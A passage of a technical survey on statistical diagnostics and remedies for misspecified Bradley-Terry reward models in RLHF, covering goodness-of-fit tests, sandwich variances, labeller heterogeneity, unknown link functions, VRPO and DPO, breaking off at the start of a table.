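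With real data, a less restricted model always fits at least as well, so the developer needs to know how much the loss would drop by chance. The usual statistic is twice the total drop in loss. If the simpler model is right and each pair has many labels, this statistic roughly follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom per extra parameter. With 100 labels on each pair in the example, the statistic for the class would be about 84, far above the 5% threshold of 3.84. Roughly 30 comparisons in total would usually be enough to reject the class. For ten responses, the test of a separate score for each response against a separate probability for each pair has 45 − 9 = 36 degrees of freedom, using the parameter counts from Fang and colleagues.

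Neither test works on a dataset in which each response appears in only one comparison, because a separate score for each response can then reproduce every label, as can any other sufficiently flexible model. The developer needs a diagnostic sample with several responses per prompt and repeated labels on every pair. For example, 200 prompts with four responses each give 1,200 pairs, and ten labels per pair make 12,000 labels. The test of whether any Bradley-Terry reward can explain the preferences then has 600 degrees of freedom and an 80% chance of detecting an average excess loss of about 0.004 nats. Ten labels per pair are too few to trust the chi-square threshold, but the developer can set the threshold by simulating labels from the fitted scores and computing the test statistic on them.

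The same sample can test a reward network trained on other data. The separate scores have an unfair advantage in that comparison because they fit noise in the sample. Each free parameter lowers the average loss by about 1/(2N), where N is the number of labels, so 600 free scores lower it by about 0.025 nats. Only a larger difference in loss suggests that the network is missing something.

### Checking triangles

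Under the Bradley-Terry model, log-odds sum to zero around every loop, which gives a more direct check. For three responses, the developer estimates the log-odds of each pair, adds them around the triangle and compares the sum with its standard error. With m labels per pair, the squared standard error is the sum of 1/(m·p(1 − p)) over the three pairs, where p is each pair's win rate.

The table applies this check to four cases. The first comes from *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026). The others are the earlier examples about unequal attention, pooled groups and careless labelling. The last column gives the number of labels per pair needed for a test at the 5% significance level to have an 80% chance of detecting the misfit.

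| Case | Win rates around the loop | Sum of log-odds | Labels needed per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority cycle | 66.7%, 66.7%, 66.7% | 2.08 | 25 |
| Labeller with unequal attention | 60%, 88%, 40% | 1.99 | 35 |
| Experts and beginners, pooled | 49.8%, 52.0%, 42.5% | −0.23 | 1,800 |
| Careless labeller | 68.5%, 68.5%, 19.5% | 0.14 | 6,600 |

The labeller with unequal attention produces nearly as large a sum as the majority cycle, so the check detects much more than cycles.

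The size of the sum is a poor guide to how much harm the misfit does. The sum is small in both examples, but the fit to the careless labeller's comparisons ranks the responses correctly, while the pooled fit for experts and beginners ranks the wrong explanation first, judged by mean reward.

One triangle rarely has enough labels to detect a small misfit, but triangles from different prompts can be pooled. The developer divides each triangle's squared sum by its variance and adds the results, which gives a chi-square statistic with one degree of freedom per triangle. If one response wins every label on a pair, the estimated log-odds are infinite. Adding half a win to each side avoids this but introduces a small bias.

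### A test for sparsely labelled pairs

Chi-square methods need many labels per pair. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024) gives a test that can work with as few as two per pair, provided there are many responses.

Imagine a walk that moves among the responses. At each step it picks an opponent of the current response at random and moves there if the opponent wins, and otherwise stays put. Over time the walk spends a share π_i of its steps at response i, and stronger responses get larger shares. If a Bradley-Terry reward r generated the labels, π_i is proportional to e^(r(i)), and every pair satisfies

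(probability that j beats i) · (π_i + π_j) = π_j.

In the majority cycle, each response has a share of 1/3 by symmetry. For a pair in which j usually wins, the left side is then 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, while the right side is 1/3. The test sums the squares of these differences over all pairs and rejects the Bradley-Terry model if the total is too large. It needs two labels per pair because a single label gives no unbiased estimate of a squared probability.

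Suppose labellers compare every pair among d responses k times in each order of presentation. Makur and Singh prove that the test can detect a root-mean-square error in the probabilities of order 1/√(dk), and that no test can improve on this rate in the worst case. With 100 responses and k = 2, the detectable error is 0.07 times an unspecified constant, and the design takes 100 × 99 × 2 = 19,800 labels.

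Comparing a random selection of pairs needs only on the order of k·d·log d labels, but Makur and Singh's result then covers only errors of order 1/√(k × opponents per response), averaged over the pairs that labellers compared. The theory also requires probabilities bounded away from 0 and 1, and a well-connected set of comparisons in which responses have similar numbers of opponents. These conditions fit a leaderboard of language models, or one prompt with many responses, better than thousands of prompts with two responses each. In practice, Makur and Singh set the rejection threshold with a permutation test, because the threshold from the theory depends on unknown constants.

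Because the test counts the two orders of presentation separately, position bias also affects its result. If labellers favor whichever response they read first, the probability that A wins when shown first and the probability that B wins when shown first add up to more than 1. With suitable weights, the squared misfit splits exactly into a part from this bias and a part from inconsistent strengths. Randomizing the order may remove the part from position bias, so a developer whose data fail the test should check that part before giving up on scalar rewards.

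A misfit near the detection limit can affect rankings. Makur and Singh construct preferences at a distance of order 1/√d from the Bradley-Terry model for which ranking by π gives a different order from the Borda count. Maximum likelihood avoids this disagreement when each item has its own score and every pair is compared equally often, because it then ranks items by average win rate, as the Borda count does.

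### When the features merge responses

Two responses with the same features φ must get the same reward. Dong and colleagues, who call φ an embedding, use this to split the excess loss in a different way. For a pair of responses, let p be the true preference probability, and let p̃ be the average of p over all pairs that φ can't distinguish from this one. Then the excess loss equals

average KL(p ‖ p̃) + average KL(p̃ ‖ fitted probability).

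The two terms are called the embedding loss and the agreement cost. The proof adds and subtracts log p̃ inside the KL divergence. The fitted probability is the same for all the pairs that φ merges, so the average p̃ can replace p in the remaining term.

In the majority cycle, the embedding determines whether the excess loss is embedding loss or agreement cost. Response 1 beats response 2, 2 beats 3, and 3 beats 1, each two thirds of the time. An embedding that merges responses 1 and 3 makes every p̃ equal to 1/2, because 2 loses to one of them as often as it beats the other. Equal rewards then fit p̃ perfectly, so all the excess loss is embedding loss. An embedding that distinguishes all three responses has no embedding loss, but no reward can reproduce the cycle. Equal rewards are still the best fit, and the same excess loss is now agreement cost. Dong and colleagues draw the two responses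 independently, so a third of the draws contain the same response twice. Averaged over all draws, the excess loss is 0.038 nats with either embedding.

Their lower bound on the excess loss is

2e + (ℓ²/2)·P.

Here e is the average of (p − p̃)², P is the probability that three random responses form a majority cycle in which every win rate is at least 1/2 + δ, and ℓ is log((1 + 2δ)/(1 − 2δ)). Each cycle has a weight of at most 1/4, which is smaller when one of its comparisons is lopsided. The bound applies to rewards whose fitted probabilities are no more extreme than p̃. In the example, the bound is 0.037 with the merged embedding, which is almost exact, and 0.012 with the full one, about a third of the true value. The DPO version in the paper's appendix has 8e in place of 2e. That constant is too large, because it would make the loss with the merged embedding at least 0.148.

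Merging similar responses adds little to e. If the embedding merges only responses whose rewards differ by at most 0.1 for every labeller, e is at most 0.0025.

Dong and colleagues measured both terms on synthetic data and three sets of human preferences: ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgements of chatbot dialogues. They used two pretrained sentence encoders on the real data, and gave each group of merged responses its own score. As the number of embedding dimensions grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The sum of the two was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. They present this as a tradeoff between rich features and consistent preferences.

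If a finer embedding keeps every distinction that a coarser one makes, as in the synthetic experiment, any reward built on the coarse embedding can also be built on the fine one. The lowest achievable excess loss can therefore stay level as the dimension grows, as it does in the majority cycle, but it can't rise. The increases in the sum must come from how the rewards were fitted. For DPO, the experiment held the policy fixed and averaged its implicit rewards within each group, so nothing was refitted as the embedding changed. For the explicit reward, gradient descent may have stopped short of the best fit. A rising agreement cost is therefore not in itself a reason to use coarser features, though overfitting can be one when the dataset is small.

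The agreement cost is also easy to misread when the reward is a restricted function of the embedding. In the three-response example, the single length feature takes a different value for each response, so the embedding loss is zero and all 0.14 nats count as agreement cost. But the labels follow a Bradley-Terry reward exactly, and the 0.14 nats arise only because the reward is required to be linear in length. Fitting a separate score for each value of φ, as in the paper's experiments, avoids this problem.

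### Why held-out accuracy is not enough

Developers often judge a reward model by the fraction of held-out labels it predicts correctly. Low accuracy can mean that the model ranks pairs wrongly or that labellers are inconsistent. In the three-response example, the best fit ranks A and C in the wrong order, so it predicts only 62.7% of new labels correctly. If the class instead contained the true reward but labellers were noisier, with reward gaps 0.39 times as large, the fitted reward would rank every pair correctly and its accuracy would also be 62.7%.

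Collecting a second, independent label on each pair separates these cases. Two labels agree 66.8% of the time in the first case and 53.6% of the time in the second. If a is this agreement rate, the highest accuracy that any model could reach lies between

a and (1 + √(2a − 1))/2.

To see why, suppose the majority choice on a pair has probability m. The best possible accuracy on that pair is m, and two labels agree with probability m² + (1 − m)², which is never more than m. Solving for m and averaging over pairs gives the upper limit.

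In the first case, the limits are 66.8% and 79.0%. The model's accuracy of 62.7% is below both, so it must misrank some pairs. In the second case, the limits are 53.6% and 63.4%, so a model with 62.7% accuracy may be close to the best possible. An accuracy between the limits doesn't show whether the model misranks pairs. Even when accuracy is below both limits, separate scores for each response are still necessary to tell whether a larger model class would help.

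Accuracy also doesn't depend on the size of the reward gaps. If omitting a feature shrinks every reward by the same factor, the predicted probabilities change, and therefore so does the loss, but accuracy stays the same.

### The variance of a misspecified estimate

Even if the model class is too small to contain the true reward, a developer may want to know how precisely the data determine the model's parameters. Standard software computes the variance of the parameter estimates by assuming that the model is correct. The variance without that assumption follows from the first-order condition.

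Let θ° be the best-fit parameter, x the feature difference in a comparison, y the label and q = σ(θ°ᵀx) the fitted probability. Each comparison contributes s = x(y − q) to the gradient of the log-likelihood at θ°. At the estimate θ̂, the gradient is zero. Expanding it around θ° gives

0 ≈ Σs − nH(θ̂ − θ°), where H = E[q(1 − q)xxᵀ],

and therefore

√n(θ̂ − θ°) ≈ H⁻¹ · Σs/√n.

The contributions average to zero because θ° is the best fit. By the central limit theorem, Σs/√n is then approximately normal with covariance V = E[(y − q)²xxᵀ], and the covariance of θ̂ is approximately

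H⁻¹VH⁻¹ / n.

Statisticians call this the sandwich covariance, since V sits between two copies of H⁻¹. If the model is right, (y − q)² averages q(1 − q) on every pair, so V equals H and the formula reduces to the usual H⁻¹/n. Otherwise, writing p for the true probability,

V − H = E[(p − q)(1 − 2q)xxᵀ].

Pairs on which the model is overconfident or has the order wrong make V larger. Pairs on which it is underconfident make V smaller.

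In the three-response example, these effects nearly cancel. The reversed pair, A against C, raises V, and the other two pairs lower it by slightly more. H is 0.439 and V is 0.427, so the usual variance is 2.28/n and the sandwich variance is 2.22/n. White's 1982 paper on misspecified models uses the difference between H and V to test the model. That test has little power here, even though the model reverses the order of A and C.

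With 3,000 comparisons, both formulas give a 95% confidence interval for θ of about −0.48 to −0.37. In this model class, θ is also the gap between A and C, and the true gap is 1. The interval is narrow and far from zero, but it has the wrong sign.

The sandwich interval covers the best-fit parameter for one comparison distribution and one population of labellers. If the developer repeatedly drew 3,000 comparisons from the same source, about 95% of the intervals would contain −0.43. With 20 comparisons of A and C for each comparison of the other pairs, the intervals would center on 0.63. The developer can see how much the estimate depends on the mix of pairs only by refitting under other weightings.

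The formula also assumes that the pairs are drawn at random. If the developer instead fixes the count at 1,000 labels per pair, the variance in the example falls to about 1.9/n, because chance no longer affects how often each pair appears.

Dependence between labels matters much more in practice. Suppose 100 randomly chosen labellers, half experts and half beginners on average, each compare the technical explanation with the story ten times. Treating the 1,000 labels as independent gives the pooled win rate a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. But each labeller gives nearly the same answer every time, so the data are hardly more informative than 100 independent labels and the correct standard error is 5.0 points. To correct this, the developer sums the contributions s within each labeller before computing V. Resampling whole labellers and refitting has the same effect.

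### Labellers who differ in reliability

A developer who records something about each labeller can model some of these differences. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, assume that all labellers share one linear reward but follow it with different consistency. A labeller with characteristics c, such as age or education, prefers A to B with probability

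σ(g(c) · (r(A) − r(B))).

The function g measures reliability and is negative for someone who tends to pick the worse response. Part of g is known in advance, because otherwise doubling g and halving r would give the same fit.

The likelihood is well behaved in the reward parameters for a fixed g, and in the parameters of g for a fixed reward, but not in both together. Liu and colleagues therefore alternate gradient steps between the two sets of parameters. They prove that the resulting estimates are approximately normally distributed around the true parameters if the algorithm starts close enough to them. Estimating reliability as well makes the intervals for the reward wider than if g were known.

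In simulations with 2,000 trials per sample size, the 95% intervals contained the true parameter 95.8% of the time with 200 comparisons, 94.8% with 400 and 95.2% with 600. The intervals were still wide, with an average length of 1.26 at 600 comparisons, while the true parameters were all between 0.25 and 0.5.

The variance formula is the inverse Fisher information, which assumes that labels follow the model, as the simulated labels did. Labellers with different tastes violate this assumption. Experts favor the technical explanation over the story by 5 and over the mixed one by 2, while the gaps for beginners are −6 and −1, and no single reliability factor turns the first pair of gaps into the second. Applying the sandwich formula to the reward and reliability parameters together would give a more defensible variance in such cases, but the interval would still surround the best fit, not any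 labeller's reward. In their 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues describe valid inference with varied labellers and adaptively chosen comparisons as a largely open problem.

Their interval for the reward gap between two responses also needs a correction. When the responses come from different language models, Liu and colleagues treat the two reward estimates as independent and add their variances. But both estimates use the same fitted parameters, so their errors are related even when different models wrote the responses. The variance of the gap should be xᵀSx/n, where x is the difference between the responses' features and S/n is the covariance of the fitted reward parameters. For A and B in the three-response example, whose features are 1 and −1, adding the variances gives 2S/n instead of the correct 4S/n, so the interval is too narrow. For two near-identical responses, the interval is far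 too wide.

Liu and colleagues also use the intervals to choose among responses to a prompt, picking the one with the highest lower confidence limit. If the model is right, the expected loss from this choice shrinks like 1/√n. But the lower limit accounts only for sampling error. In the three-response example with 3,000 comparisons, it is about −0.48 for A and exactly 0 for C, because C's feature is zero. The rule therefore picks C over A, and keeps doing so as the data grow, although labellers prefer A 73% of the time.

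## Changing the reward class or the estimator

A developer who keeps the same labellers and mix of pairs can change the best fit only by enlarging the reward class or changing what the estimator optimizes.

### Enlarging the class

In the three-response example, adding an indicator for C removes all 0.14 nats of misfit but adds one more parameter to estimate from the same labels. When comparisons far outnumber parameters, each parameter raises the expected loss on new comparisons by about 1/(2N) nats, where N is the number of comparisons. The indicator is therefore worth adding once there are about four comparisons. Fitting all 4,096 LLaMA features to 20,000 comparisons without a penalty adds at least 0.10 nats of expected loss, which is worthwhile only if a smaller class misfits by more than that. In learning theory, approximation error is the misfit of the best reward in the class, and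 estimation error is the extra loss from estimating that reward with limited data.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, work out this trade for neural networks. They assume that the true reward is a smooth function of a known embedding with d numbers. If the function has k bounded derivatives, a network with on the order of M^(d/k) nonzero weights can match it to within a constant times 1/M, apart from logarithmic factors. A reward error of size 1/M adds about 1/M² to the KL divergence, which is roughly quadratic near zero. Estimating the weights from n comparisons adds about M^(d/k)/n. Setting the two equal gives M = n^(k/(2k+d)) and a total error of order

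n^(−2k/(2k+d)).

The theorem gives this rate, up to logarithmic factors, under a specific limit on how often preference probabilities come close to 0 or 1. The rate is slower if extreme probabilities are more common. With k = 2 and 10 embedding dimensions, halving the error takes about 11 times as much data. With 4,096 dimensions, it takes 2^1025 times as much, so the theorem guarantees convergence but can't explain why reward models work at realistic sample sizes. Real rewards probably depend on far fewer directions than the embedding has.

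The theorem bounds the error in probabilities. We convert a small error in a probability p into an error in the reward gap by dividing by p(1 − p). This multiplies the error by 4 when the rewards are equal and by about 150 when they differ by 5. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend comparing responses with similar rewards. Their advice applies to estimating the size of the gap, but the order is easier to get right when the gap is large.

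Zhu and colleagues' bound for nonlinear rewards contains a term that doesn't shrink as the number of comparisons n grows. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) remove this term in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, so that the error in the network's parameters falls like 1/√n. They still assume realizability, restrict how far the parameters can range, and require the gradients of the reward gaps to cover every direction in parameter space. A network with more weights than comparisons can't meet this last condition, because n gradients span at most n directions.

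Extra capacity doesn't help when no reward can explain the labels, as with the pooled labels from experts and beginners. It also can't correct a wrong link function, recover a labeller's identity when the model's input omits it, or supply labels for pairs that nobody compared. Fang and colleagues describe more general models, such as mixtures of several Bradley-Terry models and methods that estimate every pair's probability directly. But mixtures are very difficult to analyze, and a table of pair probabilities doesn't give a developer a single reward to train on.

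### Asking only for the right order

A developer who uses the reward model to pick the best of several responses needs it to rank them correctly, even if the differences between their rewards are wrong. The objective used by Sun and colleagues is order consistency, the share of comparisons that the model orders the same way as the label. Maximizing it is equivalent to minimizing the 0-1 loss.

They prove that a model that agrees with accurate labels also tends to agree with the true reward, but their bound is weak. Suppose the model matches 99.75% of labels, and labellers choose the better response at least 97.4% of the time on every pair. The bound then guarantees that the model ranks 75% of pairs correctly. A simpler argument guarantees about 97%, because the model can misrank a pair only if it contradicts the label or the label is wrong, which happens for at most 0.25% + 2.6% of pairs.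 Neither argument helps with ordinary human labels. If the model matches 70% of labels and 75% of labels are correct, the simpler bound allows a misranking rate of 55%.

Because the 0-1 loss is hard to optimize, Sun and colleagues propose a substitute that treats each response separately. The developer labels every response as a winner or a loser, trains any standard classifier to predict the label, and uses the predicted log-odds of winning as the reward. This allows methods such as boosted decision trees, which are hard to train with the Bradley-Terry loss.

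With an unrestricted class, the classifier converges to the log-odds of each response's average win rate. For A, B and C with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0 and equal counts, the log-odds are 0, 1.42 and −1.42. The order is right, but the gap between adjacent responses is 1.42 instead of 1. In the one-feature class, the classifier converges to θ ≈ −0.63 and ranks C above A, as maximum likelihood does.

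The classifier's score also doesn't account for the strength of the opponent. A good answer that beats a nearly equal one 60% of the time gets a lower score than a mediocre answer that beats a terrible one 90% of the time. Maximum likelihood avoids this mistake when the model is correct. The classifier avoids it among responses to the same prompt if their opponents are all drawn from the same distribution, because the average win rate then increases with the true reward under any increasing link.

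Sun and colleagues tested both methods in more than 12,000 runs with six language models and two of Anthropic's datasets. A large reward model labelled the comparisons instead of human labellers. Each trained reward model chose the best of 500 responses, and the large model scored the choice. With 40,000 comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model did better when fewer than about 10% of labels were wrong, but the classifiers' performance declined less as label errors increased. With moderately noisy labels, the classifiers did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons.

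The simulated labellers in these experiments chose the better response with probability σ(c × reward gap), where c set the noise level, so the Bradley-Terry model was exactly right for rewards multiplied by c. The classifiers' advantage must therefore come from the network class, the finite sample or the training procedure. These results don't show that classifiers perform better when the preference model is wrong.

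In the same experiments, comparing responses to different prompts improved the reward models, especially when responses to the same prompt were of similar quality. Such comparisons have wider reward gaps on average. If c = 1 and rewards within each prompt are normal with variance 1, labellers choose correctly about 67.5% of the time. If average rewards also vary between prompts with variance 1, comparisons across prompts raise this to 72.5%. However, the simulated labeller scored responses to every prompt on one scale, whereas a person might struggle to say whether a recipe is better than an answer about tax.

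### Leaving the link unspecified

If the link function is wrong, the remedy is instead to estimate it along with the reward. *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* does this with a "special regressor", a continuous variable known to push the choice in one direction. It must vary widely enough to override any reward gap and any noise.

Suppose a developer offers labellers a random bonus, between −100 and 100 cents, for choosing the first response. A noiseless labeller who values that response at 30 cents more than the other chooses it whenever the bonus exceeds −30 cents. In 15% of comparisons, the labeller chooses it despite a negative bonus. Multiplying 15% by the 200-cent range of bonuses gives the 30-cent gap. Noise with mean zero moves the threshold, but its effect cancels on average, whatever its distribution.

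The full method estimates the regressor's density given the other covariates and then uses least squares. Its computation grows with the fourth power of the number of items, so ten times as many items require 10,000 times as much computation. The estimates are also noisy. In simulations with about 100 items and one comparison per pair, the estimated scores had a standard deviation of about 0.28, while the true scores spanned only 0.92.

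Kallus avoids the need for a special regressor by seeking the best policy within a fixed KL budget instead of recovering the reward. When the link is unknown, labels can't determine the reward's scale, because doubling every reward gap and stretching the link to match leaves every probability unchanged. But the scale isn't needed, because doubling the reward doesn't change which policy within the budget is best.

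We can still learn the relative sizes of the gaps, because gaps add up. The careless labeller prefers B to A and A to C equally often, so under any strictly increasing link those two gaps must be equal, and the gap between B and C must be twice as large. With enough responses and gaps of every size, this reasoning determines the reward up to scale and a constant for each prompt.

Kallus proposes three estimators. One fits, for each candidate policy, the increasing curve that best predicts the labels from the difference in the policy's implicit reward between the two items compared. It then chooses the policy whose curve gives the labels the highest likelihood. This estimator is consistent but has no proven rate, and its objective is not smooth and is hard to optimize. Another estimator replaces the curve with a local average of the labels at similar reward differences. Errors in this average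 have only a second-order effect on the estimate, whose own error shrinks like 1/√n for simple policy classes, up to a logarithmic factor. This estimator can't distinguish a reward from its negative, so the developer has to check the sign against separate labels.

The remaining estimator ranks comparisons against each other. The first-listed response should win more often in the comparison with the larger fitted gap. This avoids estimating a curve, but the guaranteed rate can be much slower. In practice, Kallus replaces the ranking count with a logistic loss on pairs of comparisons, which the theorem doesn't cover.

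In a simulation with 1,000 comparisons, Kallus varied the link from a logistic curve to one that was nearly flat for small gaps. At a gap of 0.5, the better response won 88% of the time under the logistic curve but only 51% under the flattest one. All the methods did well with the logistic curve. DPO got worse as the curve flattened, while the local-average estimator remained the best. A test with a small Qwen3 language model and simulated labels showed broadly the same pattern, but the logistic ranking version was the most stable of the new methods. That test had only four runs, so it is weak evidence about large models.

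Leaving the link unspecified doesn't compensate for a reward class that is too small. In the one-feature example, allowing any increasing curve as the link lowers the best loss only from 0.651 to 0.649, and the fit still ranks the responses B, C, A. Kallus notes that when the class omits the true reward, the three estimators may converge to different rewards, and none is guaranteed to lead to a good policy.

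The method also needs the same curve for all pairs. The labeller with unequal attention violates this, since some flaws are easier to spot than others. Kallus points out that the labels may then identify only the sign of the gap, which favors the 0-1 loss. In the labeller example, minimizing this loss with free scores recovers the order X, Y, Z but not the sizes of the gaps.

### Reducing variance with an auxiliary model

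*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) keeps the misspecified reward model but aims to estimate its best fit more precisely. It introduces variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO), which assumes that both responses in each comparison come from a known reference policy. The developer first trains an auxiliary model to predict preferences, either a larger reward model or a model that takes both responses together and whose predicted preferences need not be transitive.

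The developer then fits the primary reward model, or a DPO policy, by minimizing the average of

loss on the real label − expected loss on the same pair + average expected loss on new pairs.

The auxiliary model supplies the label probabilities for both expected losses, and the reference policy generates the new pairs for the same prompt. If the developer knows the reference policy, the two added terms cancel on average, however bad the auxiliary model is, so the best fit stays the same.

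In the three-response example, comparisons of A with C push θ up on average at the best fit, and the other comparisons push it down. A random dataset that happens to contain more comparisons of A with C therefore gives a higher estimate. The added terms replace each pair's predicted push with the average push over all pairs. With an exact auxiliary model, this removes the variance due to which pairs were drawn and leaves only the variance due to label noise. The variance of θ falls from 2.22/n to 1.88/n, the same as when the developer fixes equal counts for the three pairs. The confidence interval becomes 8% narrower but still surrounds −0.43, so the model still ranks C above A.

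If the reward model is right, every pair's average push is zero at the true parameter, so the method of Ye and colleagues has nothing to remove, and they prove that it has no first-order advantage. They also prove that, under misspecification, the variance falls if the auxiliary model's error vanishes as the sample grows. A persistent error adds a term that shrinks no faster than the gain, so a poor auxiliary model can increase the variance. If the auxiliary model overfits and memorizes the labels, the first two terms cancel and its predictions on new pairs determine the fit. Training it on separate labels avoids this.

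Ye and colleagues also prove that the estimator is doubly robust, meaning it is consistent if either the reference policy or the auxiliary model is correct. The theorem also requires the primary reward model to be correct. If that model is wrong, an exact auxiliary model can't make up for a wrong reference policy, because the estimator converges to the best fit for the wrong mix of pairs. In the one-feature example, a reference policy that overstates comparisons of A with C by a factor of five would reverse the sign of θ.

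The variance theorem also assumes that the loss is smooth, that the best-fit parameter lies inside the permitted range, and that the expected loss curves upwards in every direction around that parameter. A network with redundant weights violates the last condition.

### What the regret result shows

The regret result compares the policy's expected true reward, J(θ), with that of the optimal policy. Let θ° be the best-fit parameter and R(θ°) its shortfall. Apart from smaller terms, the expected shortfall of an estimate θ̂ is

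R(θ°) + ½ · trace(Var(θ̂) · (−∇²J(θ°))).

The theorem's statement omits the ½, but the proof includes it. R(θ°) is the error due to misspecification, and it is the same for VRPO and the standard estimator. VRPO can reduce only the variance term, which vanishes anyway as the amount of data grows.

Even the reduction in regret depends on a strong assumption, that θ° gives the best policy in the class. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that this is restrictive, since θ° is the parameter that best fits the labels. Their version without the assumption adds a bias term, which is smaller for VRPO, but the variance term may then favor the noisier estimator. Suppose the policy in the three-response example chooses each response with probability proportional to e^(fitted reward). At θ = −0.43, J still rises as θ falls. J is also convex there, so random variation in θ slightly raises the second-order part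 of the expected reward.

### Language-model experiments

Ye and colleagues first trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model to write positive film reviews, using simulated Bradley-Terry labels. The expected reward was about 0.95 out of 1 when both the reference policy and the auxiliary model were correct, between 0.8 and 0.95 when only one was, and below 0.8 when neither was. VRPO also beat DPO in this experiment, although in theory it has no large-sample advantage under a correct model. Ye and colleagues suspect that DPO estimated the preferences poorly.

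Ye and colleagues then trained policies on human labels and had GPT-4o-mini judge the responses. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, VRPO's responses beat DPO's in 78–81% of comparisons across five sampling temperatures. VRPO used a hinge loss there because the logistic loss caused unstable gradients. DPO with a hinge loss won only 40–46% of comparisons against ordinary DPO, so the hinge loss doesn't explain the gain. The improvement on Reddit summaries was modest, which they attribute to a poor match between their reference model and the data.

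Lower variance alone seems unlikely to explain an 80% win rate. Anthropic's models wrote the responses in the helpfulness and harmlessness data, while the reference policy was a fine-tuned Qwen model, so the terms VRPO adds may not have canceled. VRPO also trains on new responses labeled by the auxiliary model. Training DPO on those labels alone would help separate the benefit of extra data from the benefit of lower variance.

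### Comparing the changes

Most of the changes address a single fault, and several do not change the best fit. The limits in the table hold only under the assumptions listed beside them.

| Change | Fault | What it converges to | Main assumptions | Computing cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger class (Sun and colleagues) | Class too small | True reward, up to a constant | Bradley-Terry labels, smooth reward of a known embedding | Grows with the network | Theorem |
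| Penalty on large rewards | Separable data | A finite reward with a scale set by the penalty | None on the outcomes | Negligible | Theorem |
| Wider score bounds (Wang, Shah and Ravi) | Small-sample bias | True scores | Correct model | Negligible | Theorem, simulations |
| Importance weighting (Ackermann and colleagues) | Training pairs unlike those in use | Best fit for the target pairs | Data cover the target, known policies | Policy probabilities for each response | Theorem, toy and summarization tests |
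| Clone weighting (Procaccia and colleagues) | Near-duplicates | Fit to evenly spread responses | Gradually changing rewards | Estimating each response's share of the space | Theorem, test on one prompt |
| Restricted MLE (Jourdan and colleagues) | Slow learning from noiseless labels | True parameter | Exact labels, correct class | Constrained optimization | Theorem, simulations |
| 0-1 penalty (Jourdan and colleagues) | No parameter satisfies every label | Compromise between likelihood and ranking | Regularity conditions | NP-hard in general | Theorem on the limit |
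| Equal-length feature differences (Hollender and Kraiczy) | Reversed unanimous pairs | A fit that respects unanimity | Evenly spread directions | Negligible | Theorem |
| LCPO (Ge, Halpern and colleagues) | Reversed unanimous or majority pairs | A ranking that passes both tests | Linear reward for each labeller | Many linear programs | Theorem |
| Linear programs with slack (Nasipuri and colleagues) | No linear reward passes both tests | Scores that pass on the dataset | Known majority choices | One linear program | Theorem, Habermas Machine data |
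| Separate rewards by group or principle | Pooled disagreement | Weighted sum of the separate fits | Labels record the group or principle | Several models | Direct argument |
| Unanimous labels (Shirali and colleagues) | Pooled disagreement | Mean reward | All types judge every pair | Many repeated labels | Theorem, simulated labellers |
| First-order correction (Shirali and colleagues) | Pooled disagreement | Approximate mean reward | Two labels per person, mild disagreement | A second model | Approximation, simulation |
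| Reliability model (Liu and colleagues) | Unequal consistency | Shared reward | One linear reward, good starting point | Alternating updates | Theorem, simulations |
| Winner-or-loser classifier (Sun and colleagues) | Only the order matters | Log-odds of the average win rate | Comparable opponents, rich class | One standard classifier | Tests with simulated labels |
| Special regressor (*Semiparametric analysis*) | Wrong link | True scores, up to scale | A wide-ranging variable with a known direction | Fourth power of the number of items | Theorems, simulations |
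| Unspecified link (Kallus) | Wrong link | Best policy within a KL budget | One link, class contains that policy | Repeated curve fits or pairs of comparisons | Theorems, tests with simulated labels |
| VRPO (Ye and colleagues) | High variance under misspecification | Same best fit as the MLE | Known reference policy, accurate auxiliary model | A second model and new responses | Theorems, language-model tests |
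| AuxDPO (Gopalan and colleagues) | Policy class too small for DPO | Approximately the RLHF policy | Policy stays near its starting point | Extra variables in the DPO loss | Theory, small examples and language-model tests |

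## Training a policy on a reward that does not fit

Developers fit rewards to comparisons mainly to train a policy, which for a language model is the probability it gives to each possible response. Training turns errors in the reward into errors in what the model writes. How harmful these errors are depends on how the developer trains a policy from the comparisons and how far the policy moves from its starting point.

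### Two routes to a policy

The two-stage route first fits a reward model r and then looks for the policy π that maximizes

(average of r under π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference policy, usually the language model before this training, and β > 0 sets the price of moving away from it. If π can be any distribution, the best policy has a simple formula:

π*(a) = π_ref(a) · e^(r(a)/β) / Z,

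where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this for the reward, which gives r(a) = β log(π*(a)/π_ref(a)) + β log Z, and substitute it into the objective. The objective becomes β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). Only the second term depends on π, and it is largest, at zero, when π = π*.

DPO uses the same formula in reverse. Every policy π is the best policy for the reward β log(π(a)/π_ref(a)), which is its implicit reward. Bradley-Terry probabilities depend only on reward differences, so β log Z cancels, and the developer can choose the policy that maximizes the sum of

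log σ( β log(π(winner)/π_ref(winner)) − β log(π(loser)/π_ref(loser)) ).

This avoids the second stage, in which the developer repeatedly samples responses from the policy and scores them. With unlimited data, both methods produce the same policy if the policy class contains every distribution and the labels follow a Bradley-Terry model whose reward is in the reward class.

Real language models can't represent every distribution. As Gopalan and colleagues point out, a network has far fewer weights than there are prompt-response pairs, so its implicit rewards form only a low-dimensional surface in the space of all rewards. The true reward will usually lie off that surface. When it does, DPO is a misspecified maximum-likelihood estimator over the implicit rewards, and it converges to the best fit among them.

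### A policy worse than its starting point

The three-response example, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0 for A, B and C, came from this setting. The policy has one parameter θ and chooses A, B and C with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Training starts at θ = 0, where each response has probability 1/3. The implicit reward is (βθ, −βθ, 0) plus a constant, so the earlier fits to the one-feature class give the values of θ here after we divide them by β. The table uses β = 1.

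| Policy | θ | A | B | C | Average true reward |
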